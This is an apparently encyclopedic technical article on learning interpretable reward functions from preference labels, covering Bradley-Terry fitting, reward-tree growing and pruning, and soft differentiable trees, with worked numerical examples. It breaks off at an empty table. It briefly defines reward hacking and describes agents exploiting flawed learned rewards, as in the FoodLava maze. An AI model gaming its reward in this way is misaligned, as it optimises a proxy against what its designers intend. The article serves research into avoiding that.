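# Interpretable learned reward functions for reinforcement learning in simulated control

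## Rewards, preferences and what makes a reward readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a reward function computes at every moment from the agent's situation and action. Engineers usually write this function by hand, but an algorithm can instead learn it from people's judgements about behaviour. A learned reward function is interpretable if it is in a form that a person can read, such as a short formula or a decision tree. Researchers have mostly tried interpretable learned reward functions in simulators, where a crash does no damage and they can check the learned reward against a known answer.

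### One landing, in numbers

Lunar Lander, a standard test task from the OpenAI Gym library, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A craft starts above uneven ground and has to land gently on a pad. At each time step the agent receives the state, which here is eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, velocity in each of those directions, tilt, rate of rotation, and two sensor readings that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent responds with an action, here a pair of throttle settings for the main and side engines, and the simulator computes the next state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one complete attempt.

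Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, set out the task's standard reward. It starts from a running score:

score = −100 × (distance from the pad + speed + tilt) + 10 × (number of legs on the ground)

The reward at each step is the change in this score from the previous step. For example, an upright craft 1.0 units from the pad and moving at speed 0.5 has a score of −150. If the distance is 0.98 and the speed 0.48 one step later, the score is −146 and the agent receives +4. A successful landing adds a one-off +100, and a crash or a drift out of bounds subtracts 100.

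The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, which the agent aims to maximize. (Training algorithms usually count later rewards slightly less, by a discount factor such as 0.99 per step.) Because each step's reward is a difference, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum. Apart from the one-off bonus or penalty, the return depends only on the craft's starting and final states. A smooth glide and a lurching descent can therefore earn the same return, though a person watching both would probably not rate them equally.

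### What the person wants and what the agent gets

The true reward is the score that expresses what the person wants. The proxy reward is the function, hand-written or learned, that the agent trains on. Bewley and Lecue describe two nested loops, one in which the agent adapts to the proxy and another in which someone outside adapts the proxy to bring it closer to the true reward. Nobody can write down the true reward in real use, but in experiments it is a known formula that researchers hide from the learner. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores high on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

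Some goals are hard to express as a formula at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where it is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would express success. Other goals are easy to state but hard to learn from. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise may match the true goal perfectly, but an agent that starts out acting almost at random will almost never receive the 1. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes the usual remedy of substituting a denser reward that gives some signal at every step.

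Denser rewards cause other problems. Booth et al. (2023) found that designers overfit them to one learning algorithm and its settings, and that experts judge how good each single state and action is, while the agent maximises the sum of rewards. For example, a small bonus for being near the pad looks harmless at any one moment, but over 300 steps of hovering it may add up to more than the reward for landing.

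A small study with Lunar Lander shows how hard it is to tune reward weights in practice. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the eight weights of the task's reward to match an expert's preferences over pairs of landings. Five of them saw only the returns their weights gave each landing. Agents trained on their rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts on average. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which for five people is possible only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The other six practitioners also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. Even with the score, these practitioners adjusted the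 weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the first group.

Language models now write many reward functions, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these typically far surpass human-written ones. The process is still trial and error, which means proposing a reward, training an agent, looking at what it does and revising the reward. The reference rewards that ship with benchmarks are not a safe standard either. In one suite of simulated humanoid tasks, a scripted robot that hopped facing backwards earned about as much reference reward as the best trained robots.

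### Comparing instead of scoring

People often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. There is decent evidence that asking them which of two trajectories is better gives less noisy answers than asking them to rate each one out of ten.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people in each. The experiments used everyday tasks, such as estimating the area of a circle, the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numerical answers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. For circles, direct comparisons were wrong 6% of the time and converted scores 18%. For distances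 between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%, and the comparing group finished in a median of 84 seconds, against 305 for the scoring group. The advantage was smaller elsewhere (40% against 46% for counting spelling mistakes), but comparison had the lower error rate in all seven experiments.

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, less than a score, so comparisons can have a lower error per answer and still give a worse final estimate. Shah and colleagues showed that comparisons give the better estimate only when their noise is low enough. None of their tasks involved watching an agent move. The closest evidence for such tasks comes from Christiano and colleagues, who found comparisons easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and needed three to five seconds per answer. Comparisons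 also do not require people to agree on what a seven out of ten means, which helps when several people supply the labels.

### From labels to a reward

A preference label is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better than the other. To get from a pile of labels to a reward function, a learning algorithm needs an assumption about how rewards give rise to labels. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If G(A) and G(B) are the returns of trajectories A and B, then

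P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp((G(A) − G(B)) / β))

The temperature β, a positive number, sets how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose A has a return of 10 and B a return of 12. With β = 1, the model gives B an 88% chance of being preferred. With β = 5, the chance drops to 60%, and as β approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%. The Elo rating system in chess converts a difference in points into a probability of winning in the same way. Because the probability depends only on the difference in returns, returns of 110 and 112 also give 88% at β = 1, so labels alone cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

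Under this curve, mistakes vanish as the gap grows, which is unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability at 95%.

Learning then means searching for the reward function whose predictions best fit the labels, and the fit needs a measure. Two recur in work on reward trees (rewards in the form of a decision tree), and Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, use both:

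- The negative log-likelihood takes the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, and adds up −log of it over all labels. In the example above, with β = 1, a label for B costs 0.13 and a label for A costs 2.13. Many papers call this the cross-entropy loss.
- The 0-1 loss counts the labels that the model predicts wrongly, meaning those where it gave the person's choice a probability of 50% or less.

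The difference matters when the reward ranks a pair correctly by only a small margin. If it puts the preferred trajectory ahead by 0.1, the 0-1 loss is already zero, while the negative log-likelihood is still 0.64 and keeps falling as the gap widens. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, needs that smooth slope. The 0-1 loss has no slope to follow, since it depends only on which trajectory the reward ranks higher and not on the size of the gap.

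Thurstone's 1927 model, the main alternative to Bradley-Terry, uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. Bewley and Lecue chose it because it let them track the uncertainty in each estimated return, and noted that the two models often behave similarly in practice.

Whichever model is used, a single label covers a whole stretch of behaviour and does not show which moments led to it. This can lead to causal confusion, in which the learned reward favours something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the data.

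### Labels from a program

Human preference labels are slow to collect, and fighter pilots' labels are even slower and more expensive. Most experiments therefore use an oracle, a program that labels preferences using the true reward. Bewley and Lecue's oracle adds up the task's standard reward along each of two trajectories and gives a 90% probability that the one with the higher total is better, or 50% for a tie. An oracle lets researchers repeat an experiment as often as they like and compare the learned reward with a known one. It can still take work to set up. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours adjusting the hidden reward formulas for three simulated flying tasks until the formulas encouraged sensible flight.

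The weakness of such an oracle is that it is programmed to compare returns. It satisfies the central assumption of the learning method by construction, so an experiment with it cannot show whether people also compare returns, which there is reason to doubt. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) consider a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Of two short clips, one may have the higher sum while the other shows better driving, for instance because the clip with the better driving ends before the vehicle earns the 50 points. Someone who judges the quality of the decisions will pick the second, and earlier work that they cite found that this account fits human labels better than summed reward does. Unlike an oracle's labels, people's labels also changed when the researchers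 trained them or, in some settings, simply reworded the question, even though the underlying reward stayed the same.

Bewley and Lecue also acknowledged that people may not judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Viewers may give extra weight to the end of a clip or to its most intense moments, or judge what the agent seems about to do. Bewley and Lecue kept the sum because it is simple and mathematically convenient.

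*SPEAR* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, calls training with an idealised oracle in place of people unrealistic. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average difference was small, with agents scoring 78.6 across seven simulated datasets with oracle labels and 75.5 with human ones. With human labels, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking dataset but rose slightly on a hopping one. The averages deserve some caution, since the same oracle score appears for two different tasks. On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues got better results from human labels than from training on the true reward, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress. In some of their tests, Bewley and colleagues made the oracle err at random or judge short-sightedly, which brings it closer to a person, although its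 labels still come from the formula it was given.

### Readable by construction

A learned reward can match every label and still be wrong in situations the labels do not cover, which is the practical reason for making it readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates intrinsic methods, where the model is interpretable by design, from post-hoc methods, which produce an explanation after training. Saulières applies the distinction mainly to policies, and Bewley and colleagues extend it to rewards. In the post-hoc approach, a researcher trains a neural network as the reward and then probes it, for example by measuring which inputs affect its output most. The resulting description may leave things out, and the agent still optimises the network itself. When the reward is interpretable by design, a person can directly read the function the agent optimises.

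Restricting a reward to a readable form limits its expressiveness, the range of goals it can capture. Linear formulas are the easiest to read because each named feature has one weight and the reward is the weighted sum. They are still used, for example in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), which learns linear rewards from preferences. For pandemic policy, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the current restrictions. A lander should descend quickly high up and slowly near the ground, but a single weight on descent speed treats a fast descent the same at every height. A linear formula can express this goal only if someone adds a feature that combines speed and height.

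Neural networks can learn such combinations, and many others, unaided, which is why they became the default, but they are hard to interpret. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses three networks side by side with 256 units per layer. The connections between two such layers have 65,536 weights, none of them labelled with a meaning.

Decision trees are in between. A tree applies a series of threshold tests to each moment, such as whether the height is below 0.2 and then whether the descent is faster than 0.5, and assigns the same reward to all moments with the same results. It handles the lander's problem with two tests, and a person can trace any reward back through the tests that produced it. However, the reward is coarse because it jumps at each threshold and stays flat in between, and a tree with hundreds of branches is hardly more readable than a network.

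Readability also depends on the reward's inputs. Bewley and colleagues consulted aerospace engineers to define 30 features for their flying tasks, and a test on "distance to the other jet" may be easier to understand than a test on a raw sensor value. Even when the reward is readable, the policy is usually still a neural network, so a person who has read the whole reward knows what the training encourages but has to watch the agent to find out what it learned to do.

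## How a reward tree is built from preference labels

A reward tree consists of threshold tests and a reward for each leaf, and a learning algorithm must learn both from labels that only compare whole trajectories. Bewley and Lecue published the first method that learned such trees from human feedback. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) replaced several parts of that method, and Bewley and colleagues used the revised version in their 2023 work on aircraft handling. Both versions have four stages. They estimate a return for each trajectory, turn those returns into a reward for each leaf, grow the tree by adding tests, and prune it to a readable size.

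### Why ordinary gradient descent fails

Gradient descent lowers a model's error by making many small adjustments to its parameters, so the error has to change smoothly with them. A threshold test breaks this requirement. Suppose the recorded heights of a lander include 0.18 and 0.23 and nothing in between. Moving a threshold from 0.20 to 0.21 leaves every recorded moment on the same side, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. Moving it past 0.23 sends one moment to a different leaf, and the error may jump. The choice of which feature to test cannot change gradually at all. Gradient descent could still adjust the leaf rewards of a finished tree, but it could not find the tests.

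Bewley and colleagues knew of trees that gradient descent can train, but those trees combine many features in each test (something like 0.4 × height − 1.2 × speed + ... > 3), which is hard to read when there are 30 features. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) weakened that objection with *GradTree*, which uses gradient descent to train trees with hard, single-feature tests. Their program applies the hard test when computing a prediction but treats it as smooth when computing the gradient, a trick known as a straight-through operator. Their trees beat existing methods on binary classification benchmarks, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the method to ensembles of trees. Classification is easier than reward learning, though, because every example comes with its own correct answer. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning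 from Human Feedback?* (2023) uses gradient descent to train reward trees by giving them soft branches.

Bewley and Lecue instead split the problem into stages, each with a simpler goal that serves as a proxy for matching the labels.

### A return for each trajectory

The first stage ignores what happens inside a trajectory. It treats each one as a single item, like a player in a tournament, and looks for a set of numbers g that explains who beat whom. The revised method uses the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1 and minimises the negative log-likelihood:

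minimise Σ −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(gᵢ − gⱼ)) ]

The sum is over all labels, and trajectory j is the preferred one in each. Gradient descent works here because the estimated returns can change smoothly.

If the labels never contradict each other, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between returns widen, so no finite set of returns minimizes it. Bewley and colleagues stop optimizing when the loss changes by less than 0.00001 between steps. They then rescale the returns so their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length, which gives the final rewards a similar scale whatever the labels were.

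They also shift the returns so that all are positive or all are negative. When every trajectory has the same length, the shift does not affect any comparison. It matters in tasks that can end early, because positive rewards at every step encourage the agent to prolong the attempt, while negative rewards encourage it to finish. In the simulated landing task, where the attempt usually ends when the jet reaches the runway, they make all the rewards negative.

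The original method uses Thurstone's model and needs no gradient descent. On the normal curve, the 90% probability in an oracle's label corresponds to a gap of 1.28 between the two returns. The algorithm then finds the returns whose differences come closest to the gaps that all the labels imply, which is a least-squares problem with a standard solution:

g = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ Φ⁻¹(y)

Here y lists the probabilities from the labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts each one into a gap. Each row of the matrix M represents one label, with a 1 for the first trajectory of the pair, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the labels prefer trajectory A to B, B to C and A to C, and each gives a gap of 1.28. No set of returns can match all three gaps, because the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two. The best compromise, with the average return fixed at zero, is 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −0.85 for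 C. The solution is unique only if the labels link all the trajectories, so Bewley and Lecue always drew one member of each new pair from the trajectories that already had a label.

The two papers differ somewhat on how much the choice of model matters. Bewley and Lecue tried Bradley-Terry and dropped it. It gave most trajectories a return close to zero and a few outliers returns several orders of magnitude larger, and one mistaken label could reorder the whole ranking. In the 2022 revision, switching to Bradley-Terry made little difference to the result. The results may differ because the model was fitted with different algorithms in the two papers. Some classic algorithms for Bradley-Terry estimate the exponential of each return, and exponentials of ordinary numbers can differ by orders of magnitude.

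### Spreading the return over the steps

An agent needs a reward at every step, so the second stage divides each trajectory's return among its steps. Since the labels do not show which steps deserve the credit, Bewley and Lecue spread it evenly: if trajectory i has return gᵢ and lasts Tᵢ steps, each step gets a share of gᵢ/Tᵢ. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall into it:

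reward of leaf l = Σᵢ nᵢₗ (gᵢ/Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢₗ

where nᵢₗ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in leaf l. A leaf gets a high reward if the steps in it come mostly from trajectories that people preferred.

Suppose A, B and C last four steps each, and the first stage estimated their returns as 8, 4 and 0. The example omits rescaling, which would multiply all the returns and rewards below by the same factor. Each step's share of the return is then 2 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C. A tree with a single leaf averages these shares over all 12 steps and gives each step a reward of 1, so it predicts a return of 4 for every trajectory and a tie for all three pairs. The 0-1 loss counts a tie as an error, so the tree gets all three labels wrong.

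Adding a test for whether the craft is near its goal splits the steps into two leaves. The leaf for "near" contains three steps from A and one from B, so its reward is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.75. The other leaf contains one step from A, three from B and four from C, so its reward is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 0.625.

| Trajectory | Estimated return | Steps near the goal | Steps elsewhere | Predicted return, one leaf | Predicted return, two leaves |
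|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5.875 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.625 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

The two-leaf tree ranks all three pairs correctly but makes the gaps too small. A is 8 points ahead of C in the estimates but only 3.375 ahead in the predictions. This happens because each trajectory's estimate is spread evenly over its steps. A's one step outside the goal gets as much credit as its other steps, which raises the reward for being away from the goal. This doesn't change the 0-1 loss, but an agent trained on the tree also responds to the sizes of the rewards, for instance when it has to trade one leaf against another.

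Bewley and Lecue first tried a more exact approach, using least squares to choose the leaf rewards whose predicted returns best match the estimated ones. On this small example it does much better. It gives rewards of 2.71 near the goal and 0.14 elsewhere, which predict returns of 8.29, 3.14 and 0.57. In their experiments, however, it was brittle. Leaves visited only by especially good or bad trajectories, sometimes for a single step, received extreme rewards, while many others received rewards close to zero. It was also slow, because each new test changed the rewards of all the leaves, not just the one it divided.

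They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video game players from the results of team matches, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. TrueSkill gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree, but they had to rerun it from scratch for every candidate test, which took on the order of seconds each time. They chose the plain average because it was fast and robust. It is also easy to trace, since anyone can list the trajectories that contributed to a leaf and how many steps each one spent there.

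This method cannot separate the steps that made a trajectory good from the steps that merely came with them. Averaging over many trajectories often solves this, because a region gets a middling reward if good and bad trajectories visit it equally often. Averaging fails when the trajectories that pass through a region on their way to something else are mostly good.

This seems to have happened in FoodLava, a small maze that Bewley and Lecue built. The agent moves a dot around two walls, away from a "lava" area on the left and towards "food" in the top right corner. They collected 620 labels from 62 people on prerecorded trajectories. The resulting tree gave a large positive reward to the entire upper third of the maze. The trained agent solved most of the maze, but once it reached the upper third it had no incentive to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue attribute this to causal confusion.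 Most of the recorded trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the steps along the way earned the same credit as reaching it. Better labels help only partly. Even with labels from an oracle, the high-reward area extended too far down, and the agent sometimes stopped just below the food.

### Growing the tree

The third stage grows the tree from a single leaf, adding one test at a time. The revised algorithm scores every combination of leaf, feature and threshold, where each threshold lies halfway between two neighbouring recorded values of the feature. It adds the test that scores best, then repeats the search. The flying experiments used 30 features and up to 200 trajectories. In two of the three tasks, each trajectory lasted 20 steps, which gives up to 4,000 recorded steps and up to about 120,000 candidates for the first test.

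The two versions score the candidates differently. The original rule looks for the least variance. For each leaf it measures how far the shares of the steps are from the leaf's reward:

spread of leaf l = Σᵢ nᵢₗ (gᵢ/Tᵢ − reward of leaf l)²

It then picks the test that reduces the total spread the most. In the example, the test for nearness splits a single leaf with a spread of 8 into two leaves with spreads of 0.75 and 3.875, so the total falls to 4.625. CART, a standard algorithm for regression trees, uses the same rule to predict ordinary numerical data. The rule can be used here because the even spreading gives every step its own share, which turns the labels into a table of steps with a target number for each. Bewley and Lecue could therefore use fast existing software almost unchanged.

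The trouble is that a low variance is not the actual goal. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues proposed a more direct rule, which picks the test that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted labels:

choose the leaf, feature and threshold that minimise the 0-1 loss of the enlarged tree

The rules can disagree. Suppose four landings of equal length have shares per step of 0, 8, 9 and 10, where the 0 is a crash, and each of the six pairs has a label. One candidate test separates the crash from the other three landings. A second puts the crash and the 8 in one leaf, and the 9 and the 10 in the other. The first test reduces the spread from 62.75 to 2, and the second reduces it to 32.5, so the least-variance rule chooses the first. However, the first test leaves three ties among the good landings, while the second leaves only two ties in total. The fewest-errors rule therefore chooses the second, even though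 it gives a crash and a decent landing the same reward for the time being.

The fewest-errors rule led to better agents in the flying tasks. It also relies less on the first-stage model, because the labels record only which option was preferred, and the sizes of the gaps come from that model. Still, this example doesn't clearly show that the rule is better, since it counts a narrow preference and an overwhelming one equally, and many people would want the crash dealt with first.

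The rules also stop at different points. Under the least-variance rule, another split nearly always brings some improvement, and Bewley and Lecue let the tree grow to 100 leaves. The fewest-errors rule stops when no single test would reduce the number of wrongly predicted labels. In the example with A, B and C, it stops after the test for nearness because the tree then predicts all three labels correctly, while the least-variance rule would keep dividing the leaves. Stopping early keeps the tree small but can miss improvements that need two tests at once. For instance, a reward for being both low and slow may not correct any predictions until both tests are in place. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues also tried choosing tests by the negative log-likelihood and found it far slower and more prone to overfitting.

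Both rules are greedy, meaning that they choose the best next test regardless of what it will allow later. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, lists more scalable and more optimal tree learning as future work.

*DT-PBO* (2025), a newer method from outside reinforcement learning, grows trees from comparisons using a different rule. It searches for a person's favourite among many options, such as product designs, by asking about two at a time. To score a test, it takes the share of comparisons in which the winner falls on the right and the loser on the left, subtracts the share with the opposite arrangement, and ignores the sign of the result. A score of 1 means the test separates all winners from all losers. If each of the four landings were a single item, isolating the crash would score 3/6 and the even division 4/6, so this rule would agree with the fewest-errors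 rule.

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a worked example in which three comparisons are enough to build a similar tree. Three options have values of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on one feature, and the person prefers the middle one to both others and the lowest to the highest. A test at 0.6 separates the highest option from the two preferred to it, and a test at 0.3 then separates those two. The tree gives the region between 0.3 and 0.6 the highest value.

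Once a test has separated the two options in a comparison, *DT-PBO* ignores that comparison when choosing tests further down the tree, which helps keep the tree shallow. Reward trees cannot easily do the same, because a trajectory usually has steps on both sides of a test. A test deep in the tree may therefore still change the predicted order of any pair of trajectories.

### Pruning

A tree with 100 leaves is hard to read and probably fits some accidents of the data. The fourth stage removes tests one at a time, merging two leaves at each step, until only a single leaf remains. This produces a series of trees of decreasing size, and the algorithm keeps the one with the lowest value of

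0-1 loss + α × number of leaves

The penalty α sets how much accuracy a leaf must add to be worth keeping. Bewley and colleagues set it to 0.005. They define the 0-1 loss as a count of labels but report it as a fraction, where random guessing scores 0.5. If the algorithm uses the fraction, an extra leaf must remove more than five errors per 1,000 labels. If it uses the count, the penalty does little more than break ties. The test for nearness is kept in either case, because it removes all the errors and adds only one leaf.

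The original method prunes with a different loss. This loss compares the gap in returns that each label implies with the gap that the tree predicts, measured in standard deviations, and adds a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. Pruning reduced the tree from 100 leaves to nine in FoodLava with an oracle's labels. Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to the penalty, but they kept the same value for all four of their tasks to avoid picking the most flattering result for each.

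Pruning a reward tree can reduce its errors on the preference labels even when the penalty α is zero. The average that sets a leaf's reward is not chosen to match the labels, and a test that helped when the algorithm added it may increase errors once other tests are in place. In an ordinary decision tree, an extra test never worsens the fit to the training data, so there would be no reason to prune without a penalty.

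Small trees may also be safer. Bewley and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward models with more capacity are more prone to causal confusion, presumably because they can fit more coincidences. But a small tree can still fit a coincidence, as a change to the example with A, B and C shows.

### When two features always occur together

Suppose that the landing site has a lamp, which has nothing to do with the quality of the landing, and that in all three trajectories the lamp is on at exactly the steps when the craft is near its goal. A test on the lamp then puts the same steps into the same leaves as a test on nearness. The leaf rewards are still 1.75 and 0.625, the predicted returns are still 5.875, 3.625 and 2.5, and there are still no errors. The reduction in variance and the penalty for size are also the same. Because the two tests tie under every formula in the four stages, the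 choice depends on how the program breaks ties, for example by the order in which the features are listed.

More labels, or more careful ones, on the same three trajectories would not help. Neural networks can have the same problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a neural network can predict all the labels from the colour, and it may then choose a small red box over a large blue one.

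To fix this, the researchers ask for a reason with each label, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and training splits the network's representation of each trajectory into a part that points in the direction of that vector and a remainder. The first part has to account for the preference. In one variant, training also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories, so that colour doesn't influence the comparison. After the researchers swapped the colours, the rewards learned this way were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. With a reward tree, a person who notices the lamp could use a cruder fix and delete it from the list of features.

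The other remedy is to add a trajectory in which the two features differ. Suppose a fourth trajectory, D, spends all four steps near the goal with the lamp off, and the labels rank it above the other three. The estimated returns are now 12, 8, 4 and 0 for D, A, B and C. A test on nearness gives leaf rewards of 2.375 and 0.625 and gets all six labels right. A test on the lamp now gets three wrong, because it ranks D below A and B and level with C.

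### Starting again at every update

Labels often arrive in batches while the agent trains, and the algorithm updates the tree after each batch. The original method started each update from the existing tree. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues found that this locked in poor early choices, as the lamp example shows.

Suppose the algorithm chose the lamp when it had only A, B and C. When D is added, it keeps the lamp test at the top and adds a nearness test below it for the steps with the lamp off. The three leaves give rewards of 1.75 with the lamp on, 3 near the goal with the lamp off, and 0.625 elsewhere. This tree gets all six labels right, but it rewards the agent more for being near the goal with the lamp off than with it on. Pruning does not fix this, because the original method undoes the most recent test first. It would remove nearness before the lamp, and it never tries the simpler tree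 that tests only nearness.

The revised method therefore discards the old tree and grows a new one from a single leaf at every update. With the labels for D included, it chooses nearness straight away. Regrowing the tree takes more computation, and in principle the reward could change completely between updates, which would confuse anyone trying to follow it. In the experiments, the tests tended to settle down anyway, because each update adds little new data. With a budget of 1,000 labels for 200 trajectories, each new trajectory brings about five labels, so towards the end of training successive trees are grown from almost the same data.

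## Trees with soft branches, trained by gradient descent

Threshold tests give gradient descent no slope to follow. A soft branch provides one by sending each moment both ways at once, in proportions that change smoothly. Researchers call a tree with such branches a differentiable decision tree. Kalra and Brown's *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* (2022) presented preliminary evidence from two test domains that these trees could learn readable rewards from preference labels. Their full paper, *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023, last revised October 2024), covers pole balancing, mazes made of handwritten digits and two Atari games.

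### From routing probabilities to a reward

The basic node comes from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, who used it to classify images. The probability of taking the left branch is

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the list of numbers describing the moment, w holds a weight for each number, and b sets where the boundary lies. The inverse temperature β sets how sharp the decision is.

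A node might test whether a lander's height is below 0.20, with β = 50. A moment at height 0.18 then goes left with probability 0.73, and one at 0.23 with probability 0.18. Moving the threshold to 0.21 raises these probabilities to 0.82 and 0.27. A hard test would sort both moments the same way at either threshold, but with the soft test the predictions and the error shift slightly, so gradient descent can use the change in error to adjust the threshold.

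The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. A tree of depth d has 2ᵈ − 1 nodes and 2ᵈ leaves. Suppose a tree of depth 2 sends a moment left at the top with probability 0.8, then left again with probability 0.9. If the moment goes right at the top, it next goes left with probability 0.3. The four leaves then have probabilities 0.72, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.14. The soft reward is the sum over all leaves, weighted by these probabilities:

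r(x) = Σ P(leaf | x) × reward of leaf

If the leaf rewards are 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, the soft reward is 0.772.

A trajectory's return is the sum of its soft rewards. The loss is the same Bradley-Terry negative log-likelihood, with a temperature of 1, that the revised threshold method minimises in its first stage. That method fits a separate return for each trajectory, whereas the soft tree computes the returns. Every step from the node weights to the loss is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust all the nodes and leaves together, in one stage instead of the threshold method's four.

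Gradient descent assigns credit differently from even spreading. With the routing held fixed, a label ranking trajectory B above trajectory A raises a leaf's reward in proportion to the number of steps B spends there minus the number A spends there. Time that both trajectories spend in a leaf cancels out. In the example where A spent three steps near its goal and one elsewhere, and C spent all four elsewhere, a label ranking A above C raises the reward near the goal and lowers it elsewhere, whereas even spreading also gave credit to A's stray step.

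The new loss does not eliminate causal confusion. In the example of the lamp that is on only near the goal, if both inputs are coded as 0 or 1, their two weights in a soft node receive identical updates, so the node will generally use both features instead of picking one by a tie-break.

### Two kinds of leaf

Kalra and Brown tried two ways of setting a leaf's reward. In the first, the user lists the allowed values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each leaf learns a probability for each value. The leaf's soft reward is the average under those probabilities, and its hard reward is the most probable value. In the second, the user gives only a minimum and a maximum, and each leaf learns a weighted average of the two. A leaf that puts a third of its weight on a maximum of 3 and the rest on a minimum of 0 has a reward of 1, whether the output is soft or hard.

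The list of values worked worse, even though it sounds more informative. On a task with four true reward levels, two leaves settled on 0, two on 3, and none on 1 or 2. A plausible reason is that the loss depends only on each leaf's average, and shifting probability to the extreme values moves that average fastest. Kalra and Brown added a penalty to try to make the leaves specialise, but it left the pictures of the nodes so pixelated that they were harder to read.

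For complex images they also made the nodes convolutional. Each node passes a small filter over the whole image to detect the same local pattern wherever it appears, then computes the branch probability from the result. Every node still takes the raw image as input, rather than another node's output, so a person can study each decision separately. On the small digit task, the two kinds of node were about equally readable.

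### Soft output and hard output

A trained tree can reward an agent in two ways. Soft output uses the same weighted sum as in training, while hard output uses only the reward of the most probable leaf.

A tree's reward has a short explanation only if the output is hard, meaning that it comes from a single leaf. In a tree of depth 4, four decisions lead to that leaf, whereas a soft reward mixes all 16 leaves and depends on all 15 decision nodes. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over leaves made their classifier marginally more accurate, but they used the most probable leaf because the explanation of an average grows exponentially with depth.

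Even the hard version can be misread, because the most probable leaf is not always the one a person reaches by following the likelier branch at each node. If the top node sends a moment left with probability 0.55 and the next node splits it evenly, each leaf on the left gets 0.275. If the node on the right sends it to one leaf with probability 0.9, that leaf gets 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and is the most probable.

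The hard version of a soft tree also computes a different function from the one that training fitted to the labels. On the largest digit task, the soft tree with interpolated leaves predicted 90.8% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 81.8% for its hard version and 92.4% for a neural network.

### How well agents did

In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, agents trained on the hard output of a tree with only three nodes scored the maximum of 200 in all ten training runs. The average was 190.9 with the tree's soft output and 156.3 with a neural network reward. In three of the ten runs with the network reward, the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned, which accounts for much of the lower average.

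The digit tasks are grids in which each cell shows a handwritten digit, and the digit's value is the hidden true reward. The agent can move in four directions, and each move goes the intended way 80% of the time. An oracle compares short trajectories, so the reward learner never receives the value of any single digit. The scores below are percentages of an optimal policy's return. A random policy scores about 7% to 8%.

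| Digits in the grid | Tree depth | Interpolated leaves, soft | Interpolated leaves, hard | Listed values, soft | Listed values, hard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
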